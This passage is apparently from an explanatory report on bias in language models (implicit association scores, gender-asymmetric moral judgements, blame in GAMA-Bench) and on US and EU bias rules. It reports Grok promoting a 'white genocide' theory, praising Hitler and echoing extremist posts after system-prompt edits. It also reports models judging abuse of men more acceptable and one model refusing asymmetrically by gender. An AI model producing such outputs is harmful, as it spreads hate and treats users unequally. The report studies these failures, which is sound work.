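Sun and colleagues answer that they define bias by how a reader could take the output, so an association counts if someone could plausibly see it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This standard is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid offending its users, but less useful for predicting whether the model would treat a Black applicant unfairly, because an application would contain a name or a way of writing rather than a list of colours. The objection doesn't apply to the dialect studies, because their texts don't depend on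 colour words.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this reduces implicit bias on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the gender and career test, for example, the model attaches either a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list. The score is

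share of career words with the man's name + share of family words with the woman's name − 1

If a model gives the man's name to six of seven career words and the woman's name to five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
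| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models. Reasoning had the least effect on words for skin tone. Apsel and Jones think this may be because "dark" and "light" have so many other meanings.

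They then repeated the test with words that have no social content. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" appears near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to suppress word associations in general. It probably lets some models apply what post-training taught them about stereotypes.

### Harsher judgement of men

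If post-training concentrates on well-known prejudices, it may also overcorrect them. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imagine who had written each of 40 childish sentences, half typical of girls and half of boys. GPT-3.5 went against the stereotype in about 5 per cent of its answers for the girls' sentences and 54 per cent for the boys'. GPT-4o did so in 3 per cent for the girls' and 25 per cent for the boys'.

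Part of this asymmetry could be accurate, since many girls play football and few boys write about buying a skirt. But when one sentence described the writer's self-portrait as a picture of a boy, GPT-3.5 still attributed the sentence to a girl nine times out of ten. When it was asked why, its explanations mentioned diversity in five of those nine cases.

Fulgu and Capraro then asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Abusing a woman scored 1 and abusing a man 4.2. For torture, the victim's gender made little difference. They suggest that post-training had focused on violence against women, which is more closely associated with abuse than with torture. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations, the difference between men and women disappeared, so this bias was also covert.

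In May to July 2026, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated both tests on ten newer models. In the writer test, two models still went against the stereotype more often for boys' sentences, three did so more often for girls' sentences, and five, including GPT-5.5, showed no clear difference. These are the average scores for violence:

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
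|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
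| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Six models rated the abuse of a man as significantly more acceptable than the abuse of a woman. None significantly favoured men in either kind of violence. The last three gave the same answer to everything, so the test can't show whether they would treat men and women differently on a less extreme question. Claude Fable 5 had only a small score gap, but it refused to answer 16 of the 50 times it was asked about abusing a woman and never refused when asked about abusing a man.

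Across the ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, which fits the post-training explanation. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit it well, because its gap for torture was almost as large as its gap for abuse. The models may also have learned this preference from human writing, since Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman.

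*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used everyday conflicts, which are much closer to what users normally ask about than a nuclear apocalypse. Its test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 situations in which a user describes doing something wrong and asks for an opinion. In one, the user has spent money that a couple had set aside for their beehives. Each situation has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had another model score the tone of each reply.

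In conflicts between partners, all ten models were harsher on men. They put the full blame on male users 23 percentage points more often than on female users, and their replies to women contained more sympathy. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame was 6 points, and the models rated the act as almost equally serious for men and women.

The smaller figure, from the public conflicts, is the better measure of bias about the user because only the user's gender changed. In the private conflicts the partner's gender changed too, so a model might have been reacting to a female victim. Even if coercion by a man is more physically dangerous on average, that does not easily explain the private result, because the gap in full blame was larger for invading a partner's privacy (26 points) than for minor violence (19 points).

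Human readers who didn't know the user's gender mostly agreed with the automatic scores. The results also fit what people write online. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (2025) compared similar stories by men and women and found harsher judgement of men only in stories about friendship and relationships. The models may therefore reproduce a bias in their training data. Post-training may add to this bias, since Si and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models often used more punitive language towards men after post-training. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

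In *Real Men are Tough*, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to the dialect results. Larger models endorsed traditional masculine norms less openly but showed a stronger bias directed at men in uncertain situations.

### From a test score to a decision

Psychologists have argued for decades about what the association test for people measures, and its results correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. Similarly, Apsel and Jones write that researchers still have to establish how models' scores on such tests relate to outcomes in real use. A model with a low score may also have learned to handle this kind of test while remaining biased elsewhere.

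A test gives better evidence of harm the more closely it resembles a real task. Pairing "black" with "revolver" does not resemble any real task. Hofmann's imaginary trials are also unrealistic, because courts do not decide cases from a single tweet. The job associations are closer to a real task, because some employers use software to analyse applicants' social media posts. But most résumés are in standard English, so dialect would matter more in cover letters, recorded interviews and online posts. Landlords have discriminated against callers based on voice alone, and Hofmann and colleagues note that their method could be applied to models that process speech.

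GAMA-Bench imitates a common use of chatbots, in which the user receives the biased reply directly. No one knows whether a harsher reply changes what people do afterwards.

Organisations already use language models to label texts, and Törnberg's study tests them on nearly the same task. Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to label a message toxic when it was in African American English than in standard English, by 9 percentage points on average. If that held for ordinary posts, a site that hid every message labelled toxic would hide about 90 more of every 1,000 messages if they were written in African American English rather than standard English. The usual check, which compares a sample of the model's labels with human ones, would probably miss the problem, and the human labellers may share the prejudice.

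These studies tested the models on their own, without the cut-offs, instructions and human reviewers that would turn a biased label into a rejection. A stronger test would run the same cover letters, complaints or posts, written in both dialects, through the complete systems that employers and websites use, and compare the decisions.

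## Government rules on bias: the US order on "woke AI" and the EU AI Act

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which biases to correct in a chatbot or a hiring tool, but the US government and the European Union now have rules that affect that choice. A US presidential order of July 2025 treats some of these corrections as a form of bias. The EU's AI Act addresses the risk that developers will train systems on data they haven't checked or corrected for bias.

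### What the US order requires

President Donald Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

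The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order does not define "bias" or "ideological". Its description of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a race or sex is represented in outputs, using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex.

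The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model made pictures that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the American founders and Vikings, much as Gemini did with German soldiers. Another refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third advised against "misgendering" someone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The ban on building in judgements covers only what developers do intentionally. A chatbot that learned from web text to rate speakers of African American English as less employable may not violate it, because nobody intended that result.

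Agencies must put the principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But vendors can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

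### From the order to contract terms

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought explained how to apply the order. For every language model, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Depending on the planned use, they can also ask for system prompts, details of training and the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

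Agencies can also ask a vendor about changes it made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy EU law might therefore have to disclose that to a US agency.

*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the guidance mainly as a requirement to provide documents. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok objects that vendors evaluate their own models, that a model card can be as vague as its writer likes, and that users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government.

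Agencies have since written their own contract clauses to carry out the order. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids systems from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Although the order opposes DEI, the clause requires vendors to test for demographic bias as well as ideological and viewpoint bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. If the department finds material bias, the vendor must correct it at no extra charge or risk losing payment.

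The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, proposed a strict AI contract clause and then loosened it. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the March 2026 draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma, while the June draft banned "ideological dogma" in general. Many contractors sell access to models that other companies built, and a contractors' coalition quoted in K. Sophie Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) said such firms generally could not "guarantee model neutrality".

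The final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The government can still run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

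In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but worries that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and then refuse to work with the vendor.

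The Pentagon followed on 20 October with contract templates that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Evidence of enforcement is harder to find. Hickok's organisation and others complained that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust's death toll. When Hickok wrote in March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a military platform open to more than 3 million people.

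### Published specifications and Grok's prompt

A vendor that discloses its choices must first write them down. Some developers do this in a behaviour specification, a long document that describes how a model should act and guides its post-training. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a similar document called a constitution. System prompts are much shorter, and a company can change one in minutes without retraining the model. The change affects every later conversation.

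Small edits to Grok's system prompt can have large effects. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated posts. xAI attributed this to another unauthorised edit and started publishing Grok's prompts.

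In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction the same day.

Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said that for 16 hours a software update had given Grok some old instructions, including one saying that it was not afraid to offend "politically correct" people and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had found through experiments that these lines were the main cause, because they led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. It also said the underlying language model had not changed.

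If that explanation is right, no one could have predicted what Grok did from the published prompt alone. The disclosure that the US order accepts is useful only if it covers every instruction the model receives and the vendor updates it whenever those instructions change.

### Testing for political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political slant in late 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model then checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

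OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal questions affected objectivity the most. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all conversations, including those about recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

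Anthropic instead wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Republican policy and another to argue for the Democratic alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66.

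The small differences among the top scores depend on which requests Anthropic chose and on its use of its own model as the grader. The paired method can show, for example, when a model writes three full paragraphs for one party and a short, hedged reply for the other.

These tests show that developers can measure part of neutrality once they specify the requests and the grading rule. But equal treatment can conflict with the truth. If one party's claim about crime figures is correct and the other's is false, two equally sympathetic answers would pass a test of even-handedness but fail the order's first principle. Someone has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people with different politics will often disagree about that.

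A result also applies only to the version tested. A model that passes in November could fail in December if its developer changes a few lines of the prompt.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does not require political neutrality. Its main rule on bias, Article 10, applies to developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. They must document where their training data came from and what they assume the data measures. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

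The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 also specifically addresses feedback loops like the one in predictive policing.

The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness shows that the most important part of Article 10 is its requirement that developers state what they assume their data measures. A check of whether the data was representative might have missed the error, which was assuming that cost measured need. Even when developers state such an assumption, someone still has to notice that it is false.

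No developer has to comply with Article 10 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. Other high-risk duties start in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's bans, including the one on some predictive policing, have applied since February 2025, and older EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to AI systems.

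### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

The amendments also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, because governments and companies could use it against people. But auditors need this information to compare how a system treats different groups.

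Guessing which group people belong to is a poor substitute for data on their actual membership, because wrong guesses can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a hiring system selects 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, and the groups are the same size. A developer guesses membership from surnames and gets a quarter of each group wrong. The people labelled A are then three quarters A and one quarter B, so their selection rate is 35 per cent (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20). The rate for those labelled B is 25 per cent. The developer therefore measures a disparity of 10 percentage points when the real one is 20.

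The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions for high-risk systems. The developer may use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The developer must also limit reuse, protect the data with up-to-date security and delete it once the bias is corrected.

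The European Commission wanted to let companies use such data when doing so was merely "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and recommended keeping the requirement that its use be strictly necessary. The Parliament and the member states agreed, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

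One drawback of these safeguards is that a developer who deletes the data after fixing a bias can't use it to check whether a later version has the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues instead want companies to store everything needed to investigate an algorithm. But a permanent file on people's ethnicity or health is risky even if the company collected it for a good reason, since someone could steal it or a later owner could misuse it.

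The permission took effect in July 2026, more than a year before the duty to examine high-risk training data begins. Until then, the companies most likely to use the permission are those that already want to find bias.

### Two ideas of what counts as bias

The American order covers developers' judgement replacing accurate answers, while the EU law covers data that harms people even when no developer meant it to. The two don't always conflict. If a hiring model marked down résumés containing "women's", removing that penalty would be a reasonable response to Article 10, and the order also condemns discrimination by sex. A conflict is more likely if the developer raised women's scores until equal numbers of men and women reached the shortlist. The developer might defend this as correcting biased records, while an American official might call it manipulating representation.

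OpenAI's secret additions to DALL-E 2 prompts support the argument for the order. A government that uses chatbots to inform the public has good reason to avoid such hidden judgements. The order also lets vendors explain their choices instead of forcing them all to make the same ones.

But leaving a model uncorrected doesn't make it neutral. An image generator that draws almost every electrician as a man follows patterns in its training data, and those patterns depend on which pictures people took, captioned and posted. A developer who keeps that result has also made a choice, although the US order is less likely to treat that choice as ideological.

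The order's two principles can also conflict. Suppose a health official asks a chatbot why hospital software gave sick Black patients low scores. An accurate answer might include doctors' prejudice or systemic racism among the causes. Researchers study both empirically, yet the order lists systemic racism as one of the concepts that make up DEI. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what a ban on dogmas like DEI means in practice. A vendor that wants to keep its contract may decide it is safer for the model to avoid the subject.

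The case for the EU's approach is that many harmful biases, like the hospital software's, are unintentional. Outsiders seldom have the access to find them, but developers have the data from the beginning and can look for them before releasing the product.

Article 10 requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify which disparity matters or how large it can be. As the dispute over court risk scores showed, a system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. A company could choose the measure on which its product looks best and still document a thorough examination. Technical standards may narrow that choice, but they can't remove the conflict between the measures.

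### Disparate impact and the states

The same disagreement affects American law on disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money.

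Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a presidential order can't abolish it. Workers can still sue, as Derek Mobley and others are suing Workday, but they can expect little help from federal agencies.

The administration has also challenged a state law. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI systems, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the state was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026)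 reports the department's claim that the law would force developers to discriminate by race and sex.

Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that companies must still tell people when software materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, loans or insurance, and explain its role if the result is unfavourable. People can then correct inaccurate data about themselves and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software.

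That last condition addresses a real problem, since participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment largely followed biased recommendations. The right to correct data would have been less help to patients the hospital software passed over, because their spending records were accurate. That right also doesn't cover the software's scores. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt, and that individuals can't sue under the law.

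As of November 2026, Colorado's law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's attorney general plans to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*) objects that this promise isn't binding and that companies need more time.

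New York City has more experience with enforcement. Since July 2023, employers there have needed a yearly independent audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a large disparity and keep using the tool.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers that published neither hadn't necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether one that publishes nothing is ignoring the law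 or believes it is exempt.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors examining the same companies found at least 17 possible violations. The city relied mainly on complaints from the public and had received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never told them about it.
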